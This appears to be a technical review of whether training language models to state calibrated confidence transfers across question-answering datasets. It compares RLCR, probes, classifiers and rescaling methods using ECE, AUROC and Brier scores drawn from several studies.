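The squared-error classifier has an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, its training task, and 0.06 on SimpleQA, a much harder dataset on which RLCR's ECE is more than five times as high. But the classifier is no better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, where both have an AUROC of 0.60. Its ECE is lower there because its average confidence happened to be close to its accuracy. Testing it only on these two datasets would therefore make transfer look excellent.

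By the ECE bound, the squared-error classifier's average confidence was at most 18% on SimpleQA, where 12% of the answers were right. On GSM8K it was between 17% and 57%, and the Brier score of 0.55 suggests it was near the bottom of that range. So the classifier probably gave arithmetic answers about the same low confidence as SimpleQA answers, even though 80% of the arithmetic answers were right. The same reasoning suggests an average of about 25% on TriviaQA.

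By contrast, the cross-entropy classifier's average confidence was between 73% and 87% on GSM8K, which is reasonable for that dataset. On SimpleQA it was at least 52% and probably about 76%, which is far too high.

The training data probably fixed the classifiers' level of confidence on HotpotQA but left it almost unconstrained on the six other datasets, so small differences in training decided whether it ended up near 20% or near 75%. A less likely explanation for the squared-error classifier's low confidence is that it learned to treat missing paragraphs as a sign that an answer is probably wrong. This rule would lower confidence in most answers on the other datasets, since none of them comes with paragraphs, but the cross-entropy classifier learned from the same kind of data and did not show this low confidence. Damani and colleagues' margins of error cover the choice of test questions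 but not repeated training runs, so a second run with the same loss might also have produced a different level of confidence.

This also affects how to interpret RLCR's own results. Its ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA partly reflects an ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since its AUROC is 0.73. But the model is also right on 61% of TriviaQA questions, almost exactly its accuracy on HotpotQA, so an average confidence that suits one dataset will also suit the other.

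### Other training data and other base models

How much RLCR improves calibration on a dataset probably depends more on the model's accuracy on that dataset than on the dataset's subject or format. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with RLCR on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems that don't resemble TriviaQA, SimpleQA or CommonsenseQA. RLCR produced a lower ECE than RLVR trained on the same problems on TriviaQA (0.10 versus 0.43) and SimpleQA (0.54 versus 0.84), but a higher ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.34 versus 0.13). Ranked by the change in ECE, the three datasets are in the same order as after training on HotpotQA-Modified. If similarity to the training data determined which datasets improve, the order should have changed.

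The training data still affected the model's average confidence. After training on mathematics, where the model was right on 69% of held-out problems, its average confidence on SimpleQA was between 42% and 66%. After training on HotpotQA-Modified, where it was right 44% of the time, its average confidence was between 22% and 46%. This would be expected if the model carries over a confidence level from training. CommonsenseQA fits this explanation less well, because its ECE suggests slightly lower confidence after training on mathematics than after training on HotpotQA-Modified.

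The base model changes the pattern more. These are RLVR's and RLCR's results for three models trained on HotpotQA-Modified:

| Base model | HotpotQA accuracy, RLCR | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC, RLCR | Average ECE, six others | Average AUROC, six others, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.65 |
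| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.71 |

The three models are about equally accurate on HotpotQA and started with about the same ECE, so neither explains why one finished with an ECE of 0.03 and Qwen3-8B finished with 0.23. Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence started near 95% and probably fell only to about 85%, which would be consistent with both its final ECE and its Brier score of 0.28. If so, training ended before its confidence had fallen far enough.

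With Qwen2.5-7B, training on HotpotQA reduced ECE by 92% on HotpotQA and 54% on the other datasets, which looks like partial transfer. With Qwen3-8B, the reductions were 36% on HotpotQA and 41% on the other datasets. This isn't evidence that Qwen3-8B transfers better, because the training worked poorly even on HotpotQA. Comparing reductions across datasets means little unless the training works well on the dataset it used.

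### Errors that cancel within a dataset

Even a low ECE on the training dataset can hide miscalibration on each type of question. Suppose half of a dataset's questions are comparison questions that a model gets right 80% of the time, and half are bridge questions that it gets right 40% of the time. If its confidence is 60% on every question, its ECE is 0, although its confidence is off by 20 points on both types. On a dataset made up entirely of similar bridge questions, its ECE would be 0.20. The increase comes only from the different mix of questions, since the model behaves the same way on both datasets, but it could be mistaken for a failure of calibration to transfer.

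ECE hides such errors only when the different kinds of question receive similar confidence.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, find groups of questions on which a model is overconfident or underconfident without defining the groups in advance. For each answer, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A single difference is mostly noise, so they average the differences over similar questions. To decide which questions are similar, they train a small network on the language model's internal representation of each question, so that questions placed near each other have confidence errors in the same direction. A penalty keeps the neighbourhoods from shrinking to a few questions each, which would let the network fit noise. They then use the neighbourhoods to classify new questions as overconfident, underconfident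 or well calibrated.

The evaluation covered 12 base models on four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than across the whole dataset. On average, that region contained 41% of the test questions. In several model families, larger models had more uneven calibration than smaller ones.

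Rescaling confidence doesn't solve this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing function from old confidence to new. Both improved calibration over the whole dataset but often worsened it in the region that had been well calibrated. A function of confidence alone gives all answers at 60% the same new confidence, whichever region they come from. Correcting each region separately reduced the error in both miscalibrated regions without harming the well-calibrated one.

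These experiments used the probabilities that base models assigned to answer letters or response labels, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave open-ended answers to future work. It is therefore untested whether verbalised confidence on HotpotQA or MuSiQue has hidden regions of this kind. It probably does, given how much accuracy differs between bridge and comparison questions. These datasets label their question types or numbers of hops, so breaking results down by label would reveal the most obvious cases.

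The same cancellation happens when researchers pool datasets. *Zuse* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.035 when each source is measured separately and weighted by size. This is more than twice the pooled figure, because confidence was too high on some sources and too low on others. Damani and colleagues' calibration chart has the same weakness because it combines the six other datasets. RLCR's curve lies much closer to the ideal line than RLVR's, but an average over datasets can look good even when confidence is over 30 points too high on one and 30 points too low on another.

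### Finding the cause of an uneven result

Five checks can help narrow down why training improves calibration on one dataset and not on another. The first three need only saved answers and confidences. The other two require new runs or new grades, so it makes sense to do them last.

How much training improves calibration depends partly on the starting gap between average confidence and accuracy. This gap should be measured with its sign, before and after training, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On GSM8K, ECE was 0.20 with both RLVR and RLCR. The RLVR model was overconfident by 20 points, while the RLCR model was probably underconfident by nearly as much, as it was on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was similar. If so, the training had a large effect but overshot. If the starting gap was already small, as on CommonsenseQA, a lack of improvement is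 not a failure to transfer.

**Accuracy shift.** Accuracy on a new dataset can differ from accuracy on the training distribution, so a useful baseline is a constant confidence equal to the training accuracy. If the trained model scores no better than this baseline on the new dataset, it may have carried over only an overall confidence level. Training can also change accuracy on the new dataset, which can change ECE even if confidence stays the same. On MATH-500, accuracy was 7 points higher with RLCR than with RLVR. That difference alone would lower ECE by 7 points for a model that always reported 100% confidence, so about a sixth of the ECE improvement there is due to higher accuracy rather than changes in confidence.

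If AUROC stays high on the new dataset but ECE gets worse, as on CommonsenseQA, the overall level of confidence is wrong but the ranking is still usable. If AUROC is close to 0.5, as on GPQA, changing the level can't make the confidences useful for picking out errors.

ECE can fall during training without discrimination improving. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RLCR and two similar methods improved ECE and the Brier score on mathematics while AUROC got worse.

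AUROC can also miss errors among the most confident answers, and those errors matter most to a user who accepts only such answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measures the largest share of answers a user could accept, taking the most confident first, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. For Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, that share was 35% on HotpotQA and averaged 12% on the six other datasets. Lower accuracy on those six accounts for some of the difference.

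HotpotQA supplied paragraphs with its questions and the other datasets didn't, so comparing it with them also compares different evidence conditions. Within HotpotQA, RLCR's confidence changed with the evidence. Accuracy was 18 points lower on HotpotQA-Modified than on the standard questions, and average confidence was 7 to 29 points lower.

Researchers can separate the two changes by running the same questions with and without passages and comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) proposes this comparison as a separate criterion, because a calibrated model can still fail it. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 80% of the time with the passages and 20% without them. If it states 50% confidence in both cases, it is calibrated over the two together, but its confidence doesn't change with the evidence at all.

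Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, but used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge answers on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GPQA and CommonsenseQA. Rodriguez and Rohrbach retested the same published models using that judge on HotpotQA as well. HotpotQA accuracy rose from 62.1% to 86.1% for RLCR and from 63.0% to 87.7% for RLVR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's average accuracies on the six other datasets are identical to the original ones, so grading almost certainly explains the difference.

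If the models stated the same confidences in both tests, the HotpotQA result would reverse, and calibration training would have made calibration worse on the dataset that supplied its questions. RLVR's ECE would be about 0.12, because the model is nearly always certain and is now wrong only 12% of the time. RLCR's average confidence was at most 65%, so its ECE would be at least 0.21.

Neither figure is a mistake, since the HotpotQA prompt specified grading by exact match and RLCR learned to predict exact match very well. A small judge may also be too lenient, but even if it overstated accuracy by 10 points, RLCR would be underconfident by at least 11 points for a reader who only cares whether the answer is right. Some of its underconfidence on CommonsenseQA could have the same cause, since the model learned its confidence under a grader that rejected about a quarter of its answers for their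 wording.

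## Testing whether calibration training transfers

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. Calibration training on one dataset, where the model is right 60% of the time, brings its average confidence down to 60%. On other datasets, any of three changes could count as transfer:

- The model is less confident in general, whatever the dataset.
- Its confidence is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.
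- Its average confidence adjusts to the dataset, rising where the model does well and falling where it does badly.

These changes can occur separately. The table shows an invented model before training and three ways it might turn out afterwards, on an easy dataset (80% accuracy) and a hard one (30%):

| Stated confidence | Average, easy | Average, hard | Gap, easy | Gap, hard | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
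| Before: always 95% | 95% | 95% | +15 | +65 | 0.50 |
| After: always 60% | 60% | 60% | −20 | +30 | 0.50 |
| After: averages 70% if right, 45% if wrong | 65% | 52.5% | −15 | +22.5 | Above 0.50 |
| After: always the dataset's accuracy | 80% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three trained versions state an average confidence of 60% on the training dataset, so testing on it can't show which one the training produced. The version that always states 60% cuts the average gap on the two new datasets from 40 points to 25. Similarly, always stating 44% achieved most of RLCR's improvement in average ECE.

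Better ranking also adjusts the average a little. If $\bar q_0$ is average confidence in wrong answers and $\Delta$ is how much higher it is for right ones, average confidence on a dataset with accuracy $a$ is

$$\bar q = \bar q_0 + a\,\Delta$$

If $\bar q_0$ and $\Delta$ stay the same on every dataset, average confidence changes by only $\Delta$ times the change in accuracy. In the table, $\Delta$ is 0.25, so confidence falls by 12.5 points when accuracy falls by 50. For confidence to fall by 50 points too, the model has to become less confident in its right answers as well as its wrong ones, which requires it to detect that the dataset as a whole is hard.

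A simple measure of this adjustment is the change in average confidence between two datasets divided by the change in accuracy:

$$k = \frac{\bar q_B - \bar q_A}{a_B - a_A}$$

A $k$ of 0 means that confidence did not change with accuracy, and a $k$ of 1 means that it changed by the same amount. The untrained models in the LifeEval experiment raised their confidence by 46 points when accuracy rose by 82, so their $k$ was 0.56. A model can have a $k$ of 1 and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it is 20 points overconfident on both datasets, so $k$ has to be read alongside the gap between confidence and accuracy on each dataset.

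### Changing one thing at a time

A test of transfer needs at least two models trained from the same weights on the same questions, one rewarded only for correctness and the other also for calibration. Comparing the calibration-trained model with the untrained one would mix the effect of the calibration reward with that of training on question answering. Several training runs of each are better than one, since a second run might produce a different level of confidence.

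The test sets should differ from the training set in one respect at a time. TriviaQA differs from HotpotQA with supplied passages in the number of hops, the evidence and usually the grading, so a bad result on TriviaQA has too many possible causes. Existing datasets allow much cleaner comparisons:

| What varies | Test sets | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | HotpotQA questions, split by how often a different model gets them right | The mix of bridge and comparison questions |
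| Number of hops | MuSiQue questions with two, three and four hops | Accuracy |
| Evidence | The same HotpotQA questions from memory, with passages and with search | Accuracy, prompt length |
| Answer format | The same SciQ questions with and without answer options | The chance of guessing correctly |

The model used to split questions by difficulty should be different from the one being tested. Choosing the hard questions by the tested model's mistakes would make that model look overconfident on them, and benchmark filtering has the same effect.

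Accuracy usually falls as the number of hops rises, so a growing gap between confidence and accuracy could reflect either difficulty or the hops themselves. One way to separate the two is to compare four-hop questions with two-hop questions that a different model gets wrong as often. If the calibrated model is equally accurate on both sets but more confident on the four-hop questions, its confidence probably doesn't reflect something about long chains.

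Matching accuracy helps less when the evidence varies. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that models with similar accuracy often differ greatly in calibration, depending on whether they rely on memory, reasoning or supplied evidence. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly from memory may therefore need a different confidence correction from one that reaches 50% with supplied passages.

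The results should include accuracy, average confidence, Brier score and AUROC for every test set, before and after training. AUROC is imprecise when a test set has few right or few wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, Damani and colleagues' models got only a little over 100 of 1,220 questions wrong, and the margin of error for AUROC was about 0.06, so a gain of 0.03 there could be due to chance.

Finally, training another model on the target dataset itself helps estimate how much improvement is possible there. Suppose training on TriviaQA lowers the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.40 to 0.30. If training on HotpotQA lowers the score to 0.28, most of the possible improvement transferred, but if it lowers the score to 0.15, less than half did. Training on each dataset in turn and testing on all of them gives this comparison for every pair.

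### A grid of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA

*CalibraRL* built such a grid with Llama 3 8B. It trained one model on each of the three datasets, always with five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, and tested all three models on every dataset. The models either answered or said "I don't know", so the grid measures how well they learned when to answer.

Its main score is effective reliability, which counts +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention:

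$$\text{ER} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N} = \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{precision} - 1)$$

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. A model gets a positive score only if more than half of its answers are correct. A model that always abstains scores 0.

During training, the model writes 32 responses to each question. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, each minus half the Brier penalty on the answer's average token probability. The reward for abstaining depends on how many of the other responses are right and wrong. If one of six attempted answers is right, there is a 94% probability that the model's true accuracy on that question is below 50%, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. Abstaining then earns 0.44. If five of the six are right, abstaining earns −0.44.

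The model trained on TriviaQA scored 9.70 on Natural Questions but −1.38 on HotpotQA. The negative score looks like a failure to transfer, but the untrained model did much worse. Scores are in percentage points:

| Test dataset | Untrained | Always abstaining | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −9.11 | 0 | 9.70 | 14.40 |
| HotpotQA | −11.61 | 0 | −1.38 | 5.14 |

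Training on TriviaQA improved calibration on Natural Questions 80% as much as training on Natural Questions itself did, and improved calibration on HotpotQA 61% as much as training on HotpotQA did. By this measure, both transfers worked fairly well.

However, some of the improvement could come from abstaining more often, much as lower confidence can reduce ECE. On Natural Questions, this can't be the whole explanation. Abstaining at random can bring a negative score closer to 0 but can't make it positive, and even a model trained on Natural Questions for correctness alone got only 49.5% of its answers right. The TriviaQA model must have picked out questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

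On HotpotQA, a model might improve its effective reliability just by answering fewer questions. A model that answers 6% of the questions and gets 38.5% of them right scores about −1.4, and so does one that answers 35% and gets 48% right. The second model selects its questions much better, a difference that coverage and precision would show but effective reliability doesn't.

The model trained on Natural Questions and the one trained on HotpotQA each had positive scores on the other two datasets. Transfer between Natural Questions and HotpotQA is a clear improvement, because the untrained scores on both were negative. A positive score on TriviaQA is much weaker evidence of transfer, because the untrained model already scored 27.36 there.

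TriviaQA may be the weakest source because it gives the model the least practice at abstaining. Before training, the model got 68% of its TriviaQA answers right, compared with 43% on Natural Questions and 39% on HotpotQA. A model trained mostly on questions it can answer may keep answering harder ones instead of abstaining. But the grid covers one model and one random seed, so this explanation is tentative.

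The grid also provides little evidence about the effect of the Brier penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained and tested on the same datasets, Llama's average score fell only from 21.83 to 21.48. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewarding abstention, which probably also explains most of the transfer.

Each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, and ECE was computed only on the questions it answered. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.433 to 0.348, while its precision rose from 39% to 57%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in the answers it gave rose from about 82% to 92%. The same calculation gives increases of 13 points on Natural Questions and 11 on TriviaQA. Llama's calibration apparently improved because it stopped answering many questions it would have got wrong, even though it was more confident in the answers it still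 gave. A transfer test that allows abstention should therefore also require an answer and a confidence for every question.

### Do reasoning and copying need different kinds of confidence?

According to *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), calibration training transfers only between similar tasks. The paper divides tasks into two families: reasoning, and retrieving or copying information. Training a model to state its confidence on one reasoning task improved its calibration on others, often without reducing accuracy. It also led the model to check its own work and vary the length of its reasoning with its confidence. Training also transferred among retrieval and copying tasks, but training across the two families made calibration and accuracy worse.

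The proposed explanation is that confidence means different things in the two families. The main risk when a model copies an answer from a passage is looking in the wrong place, whereas a mathematics question contains everything the model needs, so the main risk is a faulty step. A model that learned to judge only whether it had found the right text might be highly confident in a badly reasoned solution.

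Many multi-hop questions require the model to find the right passages and then combine them, so it can fail at either step. When the researchers had models treat uncertainty about locating evidence separately from uncertainty about reasoning, supervised training transferred between the families again.

Damani and colleagues' models trained on mathematics allow a partial check of this claim. Both trained on Big-Math, one with RLVR and one with RLCR. The table adds a model that has RLCR's answers but always states 69% confidence, which was RLCR's accuracy on held-out Big-Math problems:

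| Test dataset | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, constant 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.7% | 48.3% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 15.2% | 12.0% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 43.3% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
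| CommonsenseQA | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Some of the RLVR figures are slightly inconsistent. A model that is right half the time and always certain has an ECE of about 0.50, but the reported ECEs for HotpotQA and GPQA are 0.55 and 0.53. The discrepancy is small compared with the improvement on either dataset.

HotpotQA is the best test of the claim, because the model has to find the answer in passages it reads. Contrary to the predicted harm, training on mathematics with the calibration reward improved both ECE and AUROC on HotpotQA, and the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. But HotpotQA also requires reasoning, so it doesn't belong cleanly to either family. TriviaQA and SimpleQA belong to neither, because they test recall rather than copying from a passage or reasoning through a problem.

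Transfer in the other direction didn't cause the predicted harm either. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA-Modified was more accurate than its RLVR counterpart on both mathematics datasets, and its ECE was lower on one and the same on the other.

### Whether lower confidence explains both results

Lowering confidence on all questions could improve results in one experiment and worsen them in another. Averaged over the five datasets in the table, RLCR has an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.26 for a constant confidence of 69% and 0.49 for RLVR. RLCR's average Brier score is 0.28, the same as the constant's. On average, RLCR therefore improves on RLVR no more than a suitable constant would.

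RLCR's average confidence also seems to have changed little across datasets. ECE limits it to between 30% and 66% on HotpotQA, 51% and 71% on TriviaQA, 42% and 66% on SimpleQA, and 56% and 76% on CommonsenseQA. Any single value from 56% to 66% would fit all four datasets, although accuracy on them ranges from 12% to 90%.

GPQA is the exception, with an average confidence of at most 53%. Its graduate-level science questions are probably closer to the training problems than those in the other datasets, so the model may have detected some of the same signs of difficulty. This is the only clear evidence here that average confidence adjusted to the dataset. Accuracy on GPQA was 7 points lower with RLCR than with RLVR, though the margin of error is over 4 points for each model.

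The confidence ranking transferred to some datasets. AUROC rose by 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.11 on HotpotQA, which a constant confidence score can't produce. On SimpleQA, AUROC stayed near chance. ECE fell there from 0.84 to 0.54, almost entirely because the model's confidence dropped, and the model was still far too confident.

The same drop in confidence can look harmful on an easy dataset, as it did on CommonsenseQA. If training on copying tasks lowered confidence on every reasoning task, a researcher who tested only an easy task could conclude that training across families harms calibration, while a researcher who tested only a hard task would conclude that it helps.

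This could reconcile the calibration results, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell in *Confidence is Not Universal*. Another experiment by Damani and colleagues suggests fine-tuning as a possible cause. Before training a model on mathematics with RLCR, they fine-tuned it on 500 worked solutions with critiques written by DeepSeek-R1. On the five other datasets, this model was better calibrated than the one trained with RLCR alone, but its average accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9%.

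The researchers read the model's responses and found that it often worked out the correct answer but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one instruction not to do this raised average accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit carried over from mathematics and had little to do with what confidence means in different tasks. AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 with the instruction, possibly because the unrelated numbers had made wrong answers easier to spot.

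AUROC on the target task is the best way to decide between the explanations. If training on copying leaves AUROC on reasoning tasks unchanged, the problem is the overall level of confidence, and rescaling should fix most of it. If AUROC falls below its value before training, the model has learned to rely on signs of doubt that are misleading on the new task, and estimating confidence in reasoning and evidence separately would be more promising.

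### Rating one answer or comparing two questions

Calibration training may improve only the judgement the model practised, even on the same subject. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two such judgements. In one, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

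For the numerical task, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. The target confidence was how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if eight of ten samples agreed but such answers were right only 35% of the time, the target was about 35%, with a little random noise added. For the comparison task, the target was the question with the higher agreement.

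The training questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medicine) and LegalBench (law). These are GPT-4.1-mini's results when it stated a number:

| Test dataset | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained on numbers | AUROC, trained on comparisons | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained on numbers | ECE, trained on comparisons |
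|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Training on numbers improved the ranking on all three new datasets, although the gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 even though AUROC also rose. The increase in ECE wasn't marked as significant either, but it would be expected if ranking transferred and the level of confidence didn't. The training questions may have pushed confidence too low, because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, which the model was most likely to get right.

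Training on comparisons did not improve the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on any dataset. Poor calibration would be unsurprising because the model never practised stating a number, but AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. If the model used the same internal estimate to compare questions and to state its confidence, the training should have improved that order.

The evidence that training on numerical confidence does not transfer to comparisons is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Steyvers and colleagues scored comparisons by whether the model picked the question with the higher agreement and, separately, by whether it picked the one it answered correctly. Numerical training did not improve the first score on any dataset. It raised the second from 0.66 to 0.74 on MetaMedQA, a significant improvement, and from 0.70 to 0.74 on LegalBench. Training directly on comparisons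 gave a higher second score on MetaMedQA (0.80) but a lower one on LegalBench (0.66). The second score matters more in practice, and by that measure some of the numerical training did transfer.

The two tasks also differ in timing. The model states a confidence score after it has answered, but it chooses between two questions before answering either. Training it to notice problems with a finished answer may not help it much to predict whether it can find an answer.

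A user can avoid the problem by asking for the model's confidence on each of the two questions separately and comparing the numbers. AUROC measures how well this works. On TruthfulQA, the number-trained model had an AUROC of 0.73, but when asked to choose between two questions, it picked the one it answered correctly only 44% of the time. The two figures come from different pairs of questions, but the difference is still large.

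Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidences further, raising AUROC over the three datasets combined from 0.73 to 0.76. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.74. But joint training didn't improve Llama's comparisons. Their agreement-based score was 0.66, compared with 0.69 after comparison training alone.

The choice of training dataset also affected comparisons. When the researchers trained on only one of the three datasets, performance on the other two improved little or not at all, and training on TriviaQA sometimes worsened comparisons on GSM8K.

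### Whether phrases keep their meaning

Many models express confidence in words, so calculating ECE requires converting phrases such as "fairly certain" into numbers. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a conversion that works on one dataset works on another. The study used seven models, none of which had calibration training, and seven datasets, including StrategyQA, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

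They assigned each confidence phrase a value equal to the accuracy of the answers in which it appeared. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 StrategyQA answers and was right in 20 of them, so its value was 64.5%. On new questions from the same dataset, these values had an average ECE of 0.08. On other datasets, the average was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for confidences that the models stated as numbers.

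The comparison between phrases and numbers is not entirely fair, because the researchers fitted the phrases to graded answers but left the numbers as the models stated them. The low ECE within a dataset therefore shows mainly that relabelling works. The rise from 0.08 to 0.18 is more informative, since it compares phrases with phrases.

Part of the problem is that the same phrase tends to accompany less accurate answers when the questions are harder. The accuracy associated with a phrase had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset. If the models had adjusted their language properly, they would have used "fairly certain" less on hard datasets, and answers described that way would have been correct about equally often on every dataset.

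The order of the phrases also changed from one dataset to another. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's better answers on one dataset could mark its worse answers on another. Small samples explain only part of this. The main analysis included phrases that appeared as few as ten times, and an accuracy based on ten answers can easily be off by 15 points, but the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu, Zong and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times.

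More accurate models used phrases more consistently, but seven models are too few to establish a trend. A transfer test can use a fixed set of phrases with predefined percentages, as Yoon and colleagues did, to avoid fitting a new conversion from phrases to percentages on every dataset. The test then measures whether the model uses the scale properly, without crediting it for gains from refitting the conversion.

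### Probes and classifiers on new datasets

A probe estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, so it doesn't depend on how the model expresses itself. Damani and colleagues cite Orgad, Toker and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) as evidence that these activations contain detailed information about whether an answer is true. For a probe to transfer, that information also has to take a similar form on different datasets.

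Damani and colleagues' own probes suggest that it often doesn't. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of the RLVR model, which makes it much simpler than the separate classifiers that they also trained. The table compares the AUROC of the probe, the classifier trained with cross-entropy, and RLCR's stated confidence, all trained on mathematics:

| Test dataset | Probe | Classifier | RLCR |
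|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math (used in training) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The classifier is clearly the best at ranking answers to new mathematics problems from the training dataset. RLCR ranks answers at least as well as the classifier on all five other datasets, and much better on TriviaQA. Choosing a method by its AUROC on the training dataset would therefore select the wrong one for TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the probe and the classifier both give wrong answers slightly higher confidence than right ones, so using their confidence to choose answers would be worse than choosing at random.

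The match between average confidence and accuracy varied even more across benchmarks for the probe trained on HotpotQA-Modified. Its ECE was 0.10 on ordinary HotpotQA and 0.12 on SimpleQA, but 0.81 on CommonsenseQA. Since 91% of the CommonsenseQA answers were right, its average confidence there must have been between about 10% and 28%, and the Brier score of 0.75 suggests it was close to 10%. On SimpleQA, its ECE was low because its average confidence was close to the accuracy, as with the squared-error classifier, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.51.

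These results come from one kind of probe on one model's final layer, and a probe on other layers or tokens might do better. They also don't show that the activations lack information about correctness. A probe can fail on a new dataset because that information is missing or because the direction it learned is specific to the training questions. Training a second probe on the new dataset would distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds where the first failed, the information is present but the first probe's direction didn't transfer.

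## Making calibration hold on a new dataset

A model trained to state calibrated confidence on one dataset can still be badly overconfident on a harder one. The best remedy depends on what the user has from the new dataset:

| Available from the new dataset | Main option | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with reference answers | Rescale the stated confidence | The ranking of the answers |
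| Questions without reference answers | Use agreement, or the model's judgement of its own answers | The level of confidence |
| Nothing | Train on varied datasets beforehand | The level, and sometimes the ranking |

### Correcting the level with a few labels

A label here is a question with a reference answer, against which a judge can grade the model's answer. It doesn't take many labels to correct average confidence. The user can measure the average itself on unlabelled questions, so the main uncertainty is about accuracy. If the model's true accuracy is $a$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ random questions is

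$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 30% accuracy, this gives:

| Labelled questions | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. A correction based on 100 labels is enough to remove most of the error if a model is 30 points overconfident, but could easily make its calibration worse if it is only 5 points overconfident.

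With few labels, the correction has to be simple. Platt scaling with its slope fixed at 1 uses every label to estimate a single constant. Dividing 200 labels among ten confidence bins instead leaves 20 in each, and at 30% accuracy the standard error of a bin's accuracy estimate is about 10 percentage points.

Small samples also make ECE a poor way to check the result. If 200 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.07, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy is a more reliable check.

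Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, provide a good example of how much a few labels can repair. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether other models' answers are right. The training data were graded answers to MMLU questions from eight models, roughly 10,000 from each, along with the name of the model that wrote each answer. The predictor's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. They then tested it on TriviaQA:

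| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correctness training | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on TriviaQA answers from one model | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU answers from eight models | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896 | 0.031 |

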